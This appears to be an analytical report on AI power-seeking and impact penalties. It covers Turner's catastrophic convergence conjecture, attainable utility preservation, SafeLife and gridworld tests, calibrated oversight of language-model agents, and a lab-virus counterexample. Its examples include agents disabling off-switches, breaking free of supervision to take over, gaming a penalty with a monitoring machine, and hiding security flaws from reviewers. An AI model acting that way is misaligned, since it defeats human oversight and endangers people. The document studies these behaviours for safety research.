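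Filan (2021) suggested that maximizing power in the real world would mean accumulating "a whole bunch of generally useful resources", and Turner agreed. By that standard, Minsky's agent gains power, while Chantiel's agent uses up power it already has.

The distinction is less clear during the conversion. Self-copying machines spend their early generations making more machines, and a billion machines that can rearrange matter look a lot like a generally useful resource. They aren't one only because Chantiel assumes the agent can't redirect them. If it could, then just before the last stage it would have more industrial capacity than anyone in history and could use it for anything.

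I think Chantiel's argument depends heavily on this assumption. An agent that plans well has good reasons to keep control of its machines. The first design might make poor paperclips or jam halfway, or people might find a way to destroy it. A careful paperclip-maker would therefore probably hold great power for a while before the world was turned into paperclips. Giving up control makes sense mainly if keeping it is difficult or slow, or if the agent is confident that the machines will work.

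### A model of the conversion

We can check Chantiel's reasoning numerically with a small model made for this report. The agent starts at a *hub*, which represents the world as it is now. At each step it can stay there or permanently convert the whole world into paperclips, forest or city. To represent many possible goals, we give each of the four situations an independent random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

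At the hub, the agent can pick whichever of the four has the highest reward and stay there. Its POWER, the formal measure of its ability to achieve goals in general, is therefore the expected value of the highest of four random numbers, which is 0.8. In the paperclip world it can get only that world's reward, so its POWER is 0.5. Chantiel was right that the agent loses general ability by converting the world.

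The agent whose goal is paperclips gets a reward of 1 for every step in the paperclip world and 0 for every step elsewhere, with a discount factor of 0.99. In the paperclip world, it can collect 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. From the hub, it can collect the same rewards one step later, which are worth 99. Moving from the hub to the paperclip world therefore raises its own attainable utility by only one point, while everyone else loses everything.

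The rise is so small because attainable utility already counts what the agent could do. Before it converts anything, the agent at the hub is already in nearly the best position it will ever have for getting its paperclips. This is a more exact version of Chantiel's first point, that an agent able to build the machines already has the power.

An agent that cared only about POWER would never convert the world, because it would stay at the hub to keep its options open. Turner made a similar suggestion to Filan about small test environments where the main worry is that an agent will break things. In one of them, the agent can push a box into a corner, where it will be stuck for good, or take a slightly longer path around it. A power-maximizing agent takes the longer path. Turner warned that this would be the wrong standard for an agent in the real world, where maximizing power means gathering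 resources. The hub model has no resources to gather, so maximizing POWER is harmless there, and the danger comes from the agent having a specific goal.

Most of the random goals favour conversion, because the hub has the highest reward in only one case out of four. In the other cases, the best policy is to convert the world into something and lose POWER. This is compatible with the theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power, since Turner and colleagues say explicitly that such policies are not power-seeking by definition. In their counterexample, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to one with a POWER of 2/3, yet going north-east is best for two out of three random goals. Seeking more POWER can be a detour for an agent that knows what it wants and has a direct route to it.

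### How much depends on the choice of states

The model treats the paperclip world as a single situation, which may seem to decide the answer in advance. Perhaps the agent could still arrange the paperclips in nine ways and care which one it gets. Its POWER there would then be the expected value of the highest of nine random numbers, which is 0.9 and so more than 0.8.

But the hub would gain these options too. If the agent could reach all nine arrangements from the hub, it would have twelve possible situations there, counting the forest, the city and the hub itself. If it cared enough about the distant future to ignore the delay, its POWER at the hub would be 12/13, or about 0.92. The conversion still lowers its POWER, but by 0.02 instead of 0.3.

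Before converting the world, a far-sighted agent can already do anything it could do afterwards, because it can convert the world first. The conversion therefore can't add to its options, however we divide the world into states. But the size of the loss depends on how we divide it, so we shouldn't read much into the figure of 0.3.

The loss also depends on the conversion being permanent. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. An agent that could turn the paperclips back into the old world in one step would therefore lose almost no POWER by making them.

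### How the agent reached the hub

A defender of Turner's conjecture could say that the model begins too late, because few agents are in a position to convert a planet and one that is must first have reached that position. To test this, we can add an earlier choice. The agent now starts by choosing between the hub and a dead end, which is one more world that it can never leave. The dead end also has a random reward between 0 and 1.

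A far-sighted agent heads for the highest of five rewards. Four of the five lie at the hub or beyond it, so the agent goes to the hub for 4 out of 5 random goals. It ends in one of the three converted worlds for 3 out of 5 goals, stays at the hub for 1 out of 5 and takes the dead end for the rest.

This agrees with a theorem by Turner and colleagues about where agents end up. If an agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, most goals lead it towards larger sets of possible final states and away from smaller ones. Most goals don't lead it to stay in any one particular state, and the paperclip world is the final state for only 1 goal out of 5. In the model, therefore, the agent is likely to convert the world into something, but unlikely to choose paperclips. The model doesn't show how people would fare, since they might be happy with a city.

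Whether the agent gains POWER on its way to the paperclip world depends on how far ahead it looks:

| Discount factor | POWER at the fork | POWER at the hub | POWER in the paperclip world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| About 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Near 1 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With a discount factor γ near 0, the agent cares almost entirely about the next step. At the fork it has two options, so its POWER is the expected higher of two random numbers, which is 2/3. At the hub it has four options, and its POWER rises to 0.8. With a discount factor near 1, the agent at the fork counts all five worlds it could ever reach, so its POWER is the expected highest of five random numbers, which is 5/6, or about 0.83. Moving to the hub rules out the dead end, so the agent's POWER falls slightly. For discount factors in between, POWER at the fork is 2/3 + (γ + γ²)/12, which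 equals the hub's 0.8 when γ is about 0.86.

Moving to the hub therefore increases a short-sighted agent's power and reduces a far-sighted agent's. The formal comparison between alternatives avoids this ambiguity. At every discount factor, going to the hub leads to a POWER of 0.8 and going to the dead end leads to 0.5, so going to the hub seeks more POWER.

The fork can also represent a takeover. Suppose the dead end stands for permanent human supervision, under which the agent does one permitted job forever, and the hub stands for freedom from supervision. A paperclip-maker has an attainable utility of 99 at the hub and 0 in the dead end, so it has a strong incentive to break free. This story fits the conjecture, because the agent seizes power and then uses it to turn the world into paperclips. A penalty that prevented the seizure would also have prevented the world's conversion into paperclips.

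But an agent doesn't need to pass through the fork to reach the hub. Designers put it there themselves if they give it a well-equipped laboratory and leave it alone. Learning could also raise its POWER. Under the version of POWER that counts only the policies an agent knows, an agent at the hub has a POWER of 1/2 if it knows no way of converting the world, 2/3 if it knows one, and 0.8 if it knows all three. It might discover these ways while doing the research that people asked it to do. Its ability would then have risen before it did anything harmful, and perhaps without it seeking more ability.

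### Removing people who might interfere

One could also argue that the conversion itself increases the agent's power, because it leaves nobody alive who could switch the agent off. An agent with no opponents seems more powerful than one with eight billion, even if only paperclips remain.

Suppose people stop the conversion half the time and, when they do, switch the agent off for good. The paperclip-maker at the hub then has an even chance of reaching a world worth 100 one step from now, so its attainable utility is 0.99 × 50, or 49.5. If it succeeds, its attainable utility rises to 100. That jump is much bigger than the one from 99 to 100, and it supports the idea that the agent has gained a great deal by getting rid of its opponents.

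Most of the jump is luck, however, like winning a bet on a fair coin toss. If the attempt fails, the agent's attainable utility drops to 0. The average of 100 and 0 is 50, so the attempt raises its expected attainable utility only from 49.5 to 50. That half-point gain comes from being one step closer to the paperclips.

The argument works better if people are a danger to the agent while it waits. Suppose the conversion is certain to succeed, but each step the agent stays at the hub carries a 10% chance that someone will switch it off. Waiting one step gives it an expected attainable utility of 0.9 × 99, or 89.1, while converting now gives it 100. The agent now has two reasons to hurry, to get paperclips and to avoid being switched off, and the second is power-seeking in the usual sense. How much of the conversion we can attribute to power-seeking therefore depends on what people would do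 if the agent waited.

The argument doesn't hold for the agent's ability to achieve goals in general. Removing people is useful to an agent with many possible goals only if it leaves the agent a choice of what to do. Suppose people at the hub prevented the agent from making a forest or a city, but let it stay or make paperclips. Its POWER would be 2/3, which is more than the 0.5 it would have in the paperclip world with nobody to stop it. A takeover that left the world intact would increase its POWER, because the agent could then choose among all four situations.

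### Was the agent seeking power?

The answer depends on which test we use, and in one case on which alternative we compare the conversion with.

If we judge power-seeking by motive, the agent did not seek power if it converted the world simply because it wanted paperclips. Releasing the machines is harder to classify, because the agent valued them only as a means. If every useful means counted, reaching for a piece of wire would be power-seeking too, so it is more sensible to reserve the term for means that would leave the agent able to do more, such as machines it could redirect. An agent that released the machines early to avoid being switched off would also be seeking power, at least in part.

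By the test of result, the conversion was not power-seeking compared with staying at the hub, because it led to a POWER of 0.5 instead of 0.8. Converting the world into forest would have led to the same POWER as converting it into paperclips. Since the formal definition requires only "at least as much", each of these actions technically seeks more POWER than the other. This tie comes from the symmetry of the model, and a real forest would offer an agent different opportunities from a real heap of paperclips. The tie also illustrates Tarsney's point that power doesn't always rank an agent's options. We can rank the hub above the paperclip world because the hub includes the option of making paperclips, but we can't rank the forest and the paperclip world this way because neither includes the other.

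The result reverses if we instead measure the agent's ability to achieve its own goal. That ability was 100 after the conversion and 99 after staying, so by this measure the paperclip-maker sought power, but only slightly.

The conversion was the most extreme power-seeking possible if we judge by whether other people lost control, since nobody was left to control anything. *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* distinguishes events that are catastrophes only for agents with some peculiar goal from *objective* catastrophes, which ruin the prospects of many different agents. The paperclip world is an objective catastrophe, and it even ruins the agent's own prospects of achieving almost any goal other than making paperclips.

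In a comment on *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, Andrew Jacob Sauer objected that this category lumps together events of very different badness. He wrote that if someone were about to release an AI that valued harming people, the best option would be to release a paperclip-maker first, even though that would make catastrophe almost certain. Turner agreed, and said he had never meant a catastrophe to be the worst thing possible. He also rejected the idea that handing control to an AI is always a catastrophe, because a powerful agent that helps people get what they want doesn't destroy their ability to get it. The paperclip-maker is catastrophic because it leaves people unable to get what they want, and this would be just as true if the machines had started copying themselves by accident.

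## Living patterns destroyed in the SafeLife experiments

Researchers built the video game SafeLife to study side effects. The agent earns points for working on some patterns of living cells and can destroy others, though it usually gains nothing by doing so. In 2020, Turner and two co-authors used the game to test the original form of attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an agent for losing ability as well as for gaining it.

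### How the original penalty works

The penalty comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, who started from the fact that designers often get a goal wrong and correct it later. The correction is useless if a factory robot has already broken the equipment it needs. We would therefore like the robot to remain able to achieve the correct goal, although nobody can yet say what that goal is. Turner and colleagues proposed to preserve its ability to achieve goals picked at random, in the hope that this would preserve its ability to achieve the correct one too. Their agent maximises

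R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for the task. Q_i(s, a) is the attainable utility for random goal i if the agent takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as it can, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The sums run over all the random goals. The vertical bars turn both gains and losses into positive numbers, so the penalty applies to either. Dividing by the second sum expresses the change as a share of the agent's present ability, and λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty matters.

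Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner from earlier is in the living room and has a discount factor of 0.9. A random goal gives it a reward of 0.2 for each minute there, 0.8 in the kitchen and 0.4 at the bottom of the stairs. It can collect a total discounted reward of 6.86 if it waits a minute and then does its best, 7.4 if it crosses to the kitchen now, and 3.8 if it drives off the top step. Compared with waiting, crossing therefore changes its ability to achieve the goal by 8%, and falling changes it by 45%.

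A penalty on gains alone would penalize the robot for crossing the flat but not for falling down the stairs. Most breakage, such as a smashed vase or a jammed machine, also reduces what the agent can do, so a penalty covers the damage only if it applies to losses.

One random goal may not be enough. If the goal had assigned 0.8 to the bottom of the stairs and 0.4 to the kitchen, the fall would have counted as a gain of only 8%. A third of all random goals rank the bottom of the stairs highest. With five independent goals, the chance that all five do is 1 in 243.

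Turner and colleagues penalized gains in ability as well as losses because they were thinking of shutdown. We don't mind if a robot gets better at what we want, but a robot that is about to be switched off will soon be unable to achieve anything, so hiding in the factory increases its ability compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would allow hiding.

### Relative reachability

The main rival to AUP was *relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues had proposed in 2018. It tracks which situations the agent could still bring about, and leaves out how much reward it could collect there. For each possible state x, it compares how easily the agent could reach x from the present state with how easily it could have reached x from the baseline:

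penalty = average over all states x of max(0, reach(baseline, x) − reach(present, x))

The reach of a state is 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks as the number of steps needed grows, and is 0 if the agent can't get there. In the simplest version, which ignores the number of steps, the vacuum cleaner can reach all three states from the living room but only one from the bottom of the stairs. It therefore gets a penalty of 2/3 for falling and no penalty for crossing to the kitchen.

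Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so they treated every irreversible act as equally bad. A robot that had broken one vase would receive no extra penalty for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a small world where a box blocks the agent's path. Pushing the box into a corner is irreversible, and so is pushing it aside, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box even if it pushes the box back. The older penalty was at its maximum either way, so the agent took the shorter path and pushed the box into the corner. The relative reachability penalty is higher for the corner because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else.

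Relative reachability is the special case of AUP that we get by replacing the random goals with one goal for each state, which rewards only reaching that state, and penalizing only losses. Designers can choose separately whether to penalize gains with either measure.

### The gridworld tests of 2019

Turner and colleagues compared the penalties in five *gridworlds*, tiny worlds of squares in which an agent moves up, down, left or right. Each checks for one kind of bad behaviour:

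- **Options:** a crate blocks the way, and the shortest path to the goal pushes it irreversibly into a corner.
- **Damage:** a figure representing a person paces across the agent's path, and bumping into it removes it.
- **Correction:** the agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch.
- **Offset:** the agent earns its reward by saving a vase from a conveyor belt, and shouldn't put it back afterwards.
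- **Interference:** a pallet is on its way to a person, and the agent should leave it alone.

The agent got 1 point for completing the task. The researchers subtracted 2 points for the side effect, but the agent never saw this deduction. In Correction, the agent can't both accept shutdown and finish the task, so the best result is to accept shutdown and fail.

| Penalty | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
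|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, full version | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, looking one step ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
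| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Penalizing losses was enough to prevent the damage in Options and Damage. Stopping the agent from disabling its off-switch required penalizing gains as well, and this worked only if the agent looked far enough ahead. For example, suppose a random goal gives 1 point for every step the agent is switched on. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now makes 250 points attainable, while waiting one step and then disabling it makes 249 attainable, so the penalty reflects a change of only 1. The full version fixed this by simulating nine steps, after which an agent that did nothing would have been shut down.

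Relative reachability failed two tests because it was set up to penalize only losses and to compare the world with one in which the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five with their own settings. Tests by Krakovna and colleagues are consistent with this, since both measures did well in all three of their main environments when combined with a step-by-step baseline. In a separate off-switch test, they also found that versions penalizing only losses disabled the switch when used with the never-acted baseline. They noted that penalizing gains as well as losses can hinder changes people want.

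The baseline can also hide side effects. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing for a moment means crashing. Spilling coffee in the car is no loss compared with a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for it.

Turner and colleagues used 30 random goals by default, but five were enough in Options. They took this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. Otherwise, they argued, they would have needed an enormous number of random goals to find one that resembled "don't have side effects".

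### Green cells in SafeLife

The gridworlds had at most dozens of states and one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test and noted that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife.

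SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. Simple arrangements can develop into chaotic ones. SafeLife adds an agent that moves around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. No cells spawn or die in the eight squares around the agent, so the agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it. The worlds are randomly generated and have billions of possible states.

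Turner and colleagues used four tasks. In three, the agent earned reward for maintaining grey cells on marked squares. The easiest had few distractions, the second had more green cells, and the third had devices that created yellow cells at random. In the fourth task, the agent earned reward for removing red cells. The reward never depended on green cells. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells at the end of an episode differed from where they would have been if the world had run without interference. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4.

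The earlier kind of random goal, which gave every state a separate random reward, would have been far too hard to learn in worlds this large. The researchers instead let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number. The agent's only auxiliary goal was to maximize this number, which nobody had designed to track green cells. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal from different situations. It then spent 3.9 million steps learning the real task, with a penalty whenever an action changed that ability.

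The main comparison was with an agent trained without a penalty using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Another agent, called Naive, received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value.

| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO | AUP's side effects compared with PPO | Naive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey cells, easy | higher | 28% | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
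| Grey cells, more green cells | lower | 63% | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Grey cells, random yellow cells | 111% | 39% | usually no reward at all |
| Removing red cells | about equal | about 75% | far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |

The Naive agent did well on side effects in the three tasks where the world changed only when the agent acted, because penalizing every change there comes close to penalizing changes to green cells. It did poorly when yellow cells kept appearing by themselves. AUP also has an advantage when a change is easy to undo, such as moving a crate and putting it back. An appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* proves a bound on the effect of such changes. With the discount factor of 0.97 used in the experiments and rewards between 0 and 1, moving between two states that can each be reached from the other with certainty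 within five steps changes the attainable utility of any goal by at most about 4.7, out of a possible 33.

Turner and colleagues suspected that one goal was enough because destroying a pattern reduces an agent's ability to achieve many different goals at once. But the results were slightly worse with two goals, and with eight the agent earned almost no reward. The researchers were surprised by this and had no firm explanation, which makes it harder to say why one goal worked.

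The results also depended heavily on the settings. In a second set of runs on the easiest task, AUP earned 98% of PPO's reward but caused just over half of PPO's side effects, compared with 28% in the first set. Raising the final value of λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the side-effect score from 2.19 to 0.99, but it cut the reward from 30.9 to 12.1. With λ at 5, the agent stopped moving and scored 0 on both. In the main comparison, the researchers tested the agents in the worlds they had trained in. When every training episode used a new world, the best version still matched PPO's reward but reduced side effects by only about a fifth.

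The agents in these older experiments were small neural networks that learned one game from scratch in about eight hours on a graphics processor. The experiments showed that a penalty could reduce damage in a complicated world without anyone listing what to protect, which many people had doubted. They don't show how well such a penalty would work on the language-model agents that companies use today.

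### Does SafeLife count against Turner's conjecture?

An agent that destroys patterns of green cells on its way to a goal does damage, but it isn't seeking power by any of the tests in this report. It doesn't destroy them to become more able, and if Turner and colleagues are right about why the penalty worked, the destruction usually leaves it less able. The game also has nobody else in it who could lose control.

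Krakovna raised this in a written exchange with Turner about a newer penalty, which would apply only when an agent became more able to achieve its own goal. They agreed that the penalty would do badly in SafeLife. Turner said this was because the catastrophic convergence conjecture didn't apply there. Krakovna replied that if she cared only about green patterns and couldn't make new ones, it would be "cold comfort" that the agent hadn't sought power. The agent would still have destroyed her ability to get what she wanted, which is how the conjecture defines a catastrophe.

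Turner answered that SafeLife is too simple a world to be relevant to the conjecture. He was thinking about far more capable systems. If a system was smart enough to know that breaking vases would get it into trouble, he expected it to avoid breaking them as long as people had power over it. He therefore thought the first problem to solve was preventing the system from taking that power away.

I think Turner is right about the scope of the conjecture. He had excluded simple games when he proposed it, and SafeLife has no rivals to overpower and few resources to hoard. An agent there has little opportunity to seek power, so we learn almost nothing from seeing it do damage without seeking power. Krakovna's example is also a catastrophe only for somebody with very unusual values, since most people's prospects don't depend on one kind of pattern.

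But Krakovna's objection also holds outside the game, because even in a world with many agents, one party can lose something without another gaining it. In the real world, people can also punish the agent or switch it off, so a clever agent has a reason to avoid damage that people would notice in time. It has much less reason to avoid damage that they would notice too late or that it didn't foresee.

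If SafeLife is too simple to count against the conjecture, AUP's success there can't count in the conjecture's favour. That success also can't support a penalty on gains alone, because the agents in SafeLife were penalized for losses too, and Turner and colleagues didn't test the two halves of the penalty separately there. The closest evidence is from the gridworlds, where penalizing losses alone prevented the breakage.

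### Calibrated oversight in 2026

The most direct descendant of AUP is a method by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, called Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO). It supervises an agent while it works and doesn't require retraining. The agent proposes several actions, and CCO picks the one with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λ × Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

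U is the agent's own rating of the action and a₀ is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. This is almost the formula from 2019, but the q's can now be any scores, not just attainable utilities. For example, they can be marks out of ten from a weaker language model that reviews the action.

The other change is that λ adjusts itself. The designer chooses a tolerable rate of harmful actions, α (alpha), and after each action CCO updates

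new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

where harm is between 0 and 1 and η (eta) sets the size of the adjustment. With η at 0.3 and α at 5%, one fully harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel out one harmful action, which is how the rate settles near 1 in 20. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate can't exceed α, provided that the fallback is always harmless and the reviewers' scores always distinguish other actions from it. If every reviewer gives a harmful action the same score as the fallback, no value of λ will stop it.

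Their largest test used 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote three solutions to each problem, putting a different amount of work into each. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough solution. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each solution after seeing only four randomly chosen files from the project. The least thorough solution was the fallback.

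| Method | Solutions with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| CCO, target 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| CCO, target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% |

CCO hit its targets closely but lost much of its performance. At the 5% target, it solved only slightly more problems than the fallback did. It lost less performance in a second test, on text-based adventure games in which players can lie, steal and kill. In one game, with a target of 10%, CCO cut the rate of avoidable ethical violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the reward fell from 54 to 49. In another, with the same target, it cut the rate from 30.0% to 8.2% and kept 76% of the reward.

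Only the third experiment, in an appendix, tested side effects like those in SafeLife. The other two tested sabotage through hidden security flaws and ethics in games. In the third, an agent crosses a grid where eight species live, more densely in summer than in winter, and harms whatever is in the squares it enters. Overman and Bayati compared CCO with AUP at a fixed λ, using scores that measured the agent's ability to avoid harming each species. Both methods caused harm on about 22.5% of steps, but CCO earned more reward (70 compared with 62) and its rate of harm varied much less between runs.

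It isn't clear that CCO did less damage. In the two sample journeys, the AUP agent's harm totalled 107 (88 in summer and 19 in winter), and the CCO agent's totalled 116 (61 in summer and 55 in winter). Overman and Bayati call the extra harm in winter the correct trade-off, because the agent explored nearly twice as many squares. But CCO's adjustment in this experiment counted only whether a step did any harm, so harming twenty creatures in one step counted the same as harming one. Relative reachability was meant to correct a similar fault.

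CCO also loses the main attraction of the original penalty, which was that nobody had to say what counted as harm. Someone now has to recognise each harmful action for λ to adjust. The two-sided formula is also harder to justify for safety scores than for abilities, because a solution that the reviewers consider two points safer than the fallback receives the same penalty as one they consider two points more dangerous. CCO would become more cautious about viruses only after one had escaped, and Overman and Bayati themselves say that it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes because it controls a long-run rate.

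### Other tests on language-model agents

Most recent work on the side effects of language-model agents measures or blocks those effects rather than training agents to avoid them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces the problem back to relative reachability and notes that researchers have mostly studied it in language-model agents at the evaluation stage.

*RLVP* (2026) is an exception. Its training method rewards an agent for finishing the task and separately penalises harmful steps. The penalties enforce rules such as reading a record before changing it and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. On simple system-administration and customer-service tasks, violations fell almost to zero and the agents still succeeded at a high rate. On a harder benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions roughly sixfold. But the small model in that test rarely completed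 the task with or without the penalty, so the result is weak evidence of how the penalty would affect a capable agent's performance. Designers also have to think of the rules in advance, something impact measures were meant to avoid.

*POLAR* (2026) is closer to relative reachability. Before an agent uses a tool, such as a command that cancels an order, POLAR searches for later commands that could undo the effect. An action with an exact inverse can get a full score, one the agent can only partly make up for gets less, and one that can't be undone or that affects the outside world gets zero. The scores rely on people's descriptions of how the commands relate, so POLAR doesn't have to learn what the agent could achieve.

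Current agents cause both kinds of change that a two-sided penalty is meant to discourage. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) groups the unintended harms of computer-use agents. In one group, the agent makes sweeping deletions, treating backups and saved work as clutter. In another, which accounts for 7.8% of cases, the agent installs software or changes system-wide settings to make sure it succeeds, even when safer options exist. Deletions reduce what the agent can do later, and the new software often increases it.

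No penalty of this kind may be able to prevent a large share of the damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs the agent did something unauthorised, such as contacting the wrong person, and this was nearly as common (12.8%) in runs where it achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% when the instructions were ambiguous and averaged 8.4% for the other kinds of trap. An email to the wrong Alex is no harder to undo than an email to the right one, and the two change the agent's abilities about equally. The agent needs to ask which Alex the user meant. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, none of the trained versions learned to ask about ambiguous contacts they hadn't seen in training.

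## A virus that escapes from a laboratory run by an AI

The penalty in the SafeLife experiments applied to losses of ability as well as gains. In 2020, Turner proposed a version that applies only when an agent becomes more able to achieve its own goal. If his conjecture was right, designers could use this version to prevent catastrophes without penalizing lost ability. Victoria Krakovna responded with the example of an AI that designs viruses and lets one out of the laboratory. The new penalty would apply if the AI read a biology textbook, but not if the virus caused a pandemic.

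### How Turner rebuilt the penalty

Turner started from the original formula, equation 1, and made survival the only extra goal, giving the agent 1 point for every step it is switched on. Survival seemed a good stand-in for power, since money, computers and control of the off-switch all help an agent stay on. Turner thought the formula would penalize the power gained in all the classic stories of AI catastrophe if it compared the agent's abilities after a week or so instead of after a single step. The formula also needed no information about human values.

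But a clever agent could cheat by building a machine that watches its behaviour and, whenever the agent seems to be pursuing survival, limits its chance of survival to what it was at the start. The agent's measured ability to survive would then stay the same however much power it gained. The machine wouldn't get in its way, because the agent doesn't care about survival for its own sake. The same kind of trick works against random goals.

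Turner therefore replaced the extra goal with the agent's own goal R:

Equation 2: R(s, a) − λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)| / Q(s, ∅)

Q(s, a) is now the agent's attainable utility for its own goal if it takes action a, and the other symbols mean the same as in the original formula. Turner reasoned that an agent gains power to get more of what it wants, so penalizing increases in its ability to get what it wants removes the motive. The watching machine no longer helps the agent, because limiting the measured ability would also limit the ability the agent cares about.

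The formula measures the agent's ability to earn reward, but the agent now maximizes its reward minus the penalty, and one might worry that it could become far better at that without this showing up in the formula. Turner pointed out that reward minus a penalty can never exceed the reward, so the agent's ability to earn reward is an upper limit on its ability to earn reward minus the penalty. He acknowledged that the agent could still improve up to that limit, but didn't think this was a big problem.

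Equation 2 also penalizes the agent for ordinary work. If it makes a paperclip while the alternative is to do nothing, the paperclip itself counts towards the difference. Turner wanted the agent to earn as much as it could in the present step, provided that it didn't end the step in a stronger position. So he left out the immediate reward and compared only the situations that follow:

Equation 3: R(s, a) − λ × |V(after a) − V(after ∅)| / Q(s, ∅)

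V is the optimal value of a situation for the agent's own goal, averaged over the possible results if chance plays a part. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, noted that this is safe only if the agent can safely be allowed to take whatever reward it can get in a single step, since the penalty no longer covers such gains.

The next problem was the scale. Dividing by Q(s, ∅) makes the penalty weaker as the agent becomes more powerful, and Turner thought late gains were the dangerous ones. Suppose attainable utility runs from 0 to 1. An agent might get from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions, but getting from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably mean taking power from people. For a superintelligent agent, moreover, hardly anything short of shutdown changes attainable utility by much. Even locking it in a sealed computer might barely reduce the figure,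 because the figure assumes that the agent plays its hand almost perfectly. Turner therefore divided by the cost of inaction, which is the reward the agent would give up by waiting one step:

Equation 4: R(s, a) − λ × |V(after a) − V(after ∅)| / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

The agent usually loses little by waiting a step, so a small gain can be a large fraction of that loss. The earlier equations barely penalize disabling an off-switch, because the agent could also do it a step later. Equation 4 penalizes this substantially, because the loss from waiting that step is as small as the gain. If the agent loses nothing by waiting, it does nothing.

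Finally, Turner removed the penalty for losses:

Equation 5: R(s, a) − λ × max(0, V(after a) − V(after ∅)) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

The agent already seeks reward, so it has a reason not to destroy its ability to earn it. Turner also wanted to allow mild plans. An agent that passes up the most effective plan often ends up with a lower attainable utility, so a penalty on losses would discourage milder plans. Under equation 5, the agent can also use up a one-off opportunity without a penalty.

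Turner tested equation 5 only in Correction, the gridworld with the off-switch. With a simple one-step version of equation 1, the agent disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less. With equation 5, it accepted shutdown unless λ was 0.125 or less. Turner called this a sanity check and left open whether equation 5 would encourage mild behaviour in richer worlds. Krakovna considered one gridworld far from sufficient. Correction also couldn't have revealed the problem with the virus, because it only tests whether an agent lets people switch it off.

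### Krakovna's counterexample

Krakovna imagined a general AI developing new viruses in a synthetic biology laboratory. The AI accidentally lets one escape, and the pandemic kills most or all life on the planet. The AI is rewarded for designing viruses, and the pandemic doesn't help it design more, so Equation 5 doesn't penalize the pandemic. It does penalize the AI for reading biology textbooks, because reading them makes it better at designing viruses.

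She also pointed out that the global catastrophes people worry about apart from AI, such as pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change, do not require anyone to take over the world. Since our world is fairly fragile, she thought a superintelligent AI could easily trigger one without taking over. She was therefore not convinced that Turner's conjecture was true.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described the gap in the reasoning more generally. An event has an impact on people when it changes *their* ability to get what they want, but equation 5 measures the *AI's* ability to get what it wants, and the AI's goals differ from theirs. Limiting the AI's ability protects people only if whatever would hurt them also makes the AI more able. The conjecture claims roughly this, but the virus is a counterexample.

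The virus could escape without the AI making a mistake, so the escape can't be dismissed as an accident outside the conjecture, which covers only what goals reward. Suppose that decontaminating the equipment takes time the AI could spend designing viruses, and that the laboratory runs without human help. Even if the AI foresees the pandemic perfectly, it has no reason to decontaminate, because its goal doesn't involve people. Its optimal policy is then catastrophic, although it gains no power and doesn't value harm for its own sake. This is a counterexample to the strong version of the conjecture that Collman proposed. Turner claimed only that unaligned goals "tend" to lead to catastrophe through power-seeking, which a single exception doesn't refute. How much the exception matters depends on how often people give capable systems goals and equipment like these.

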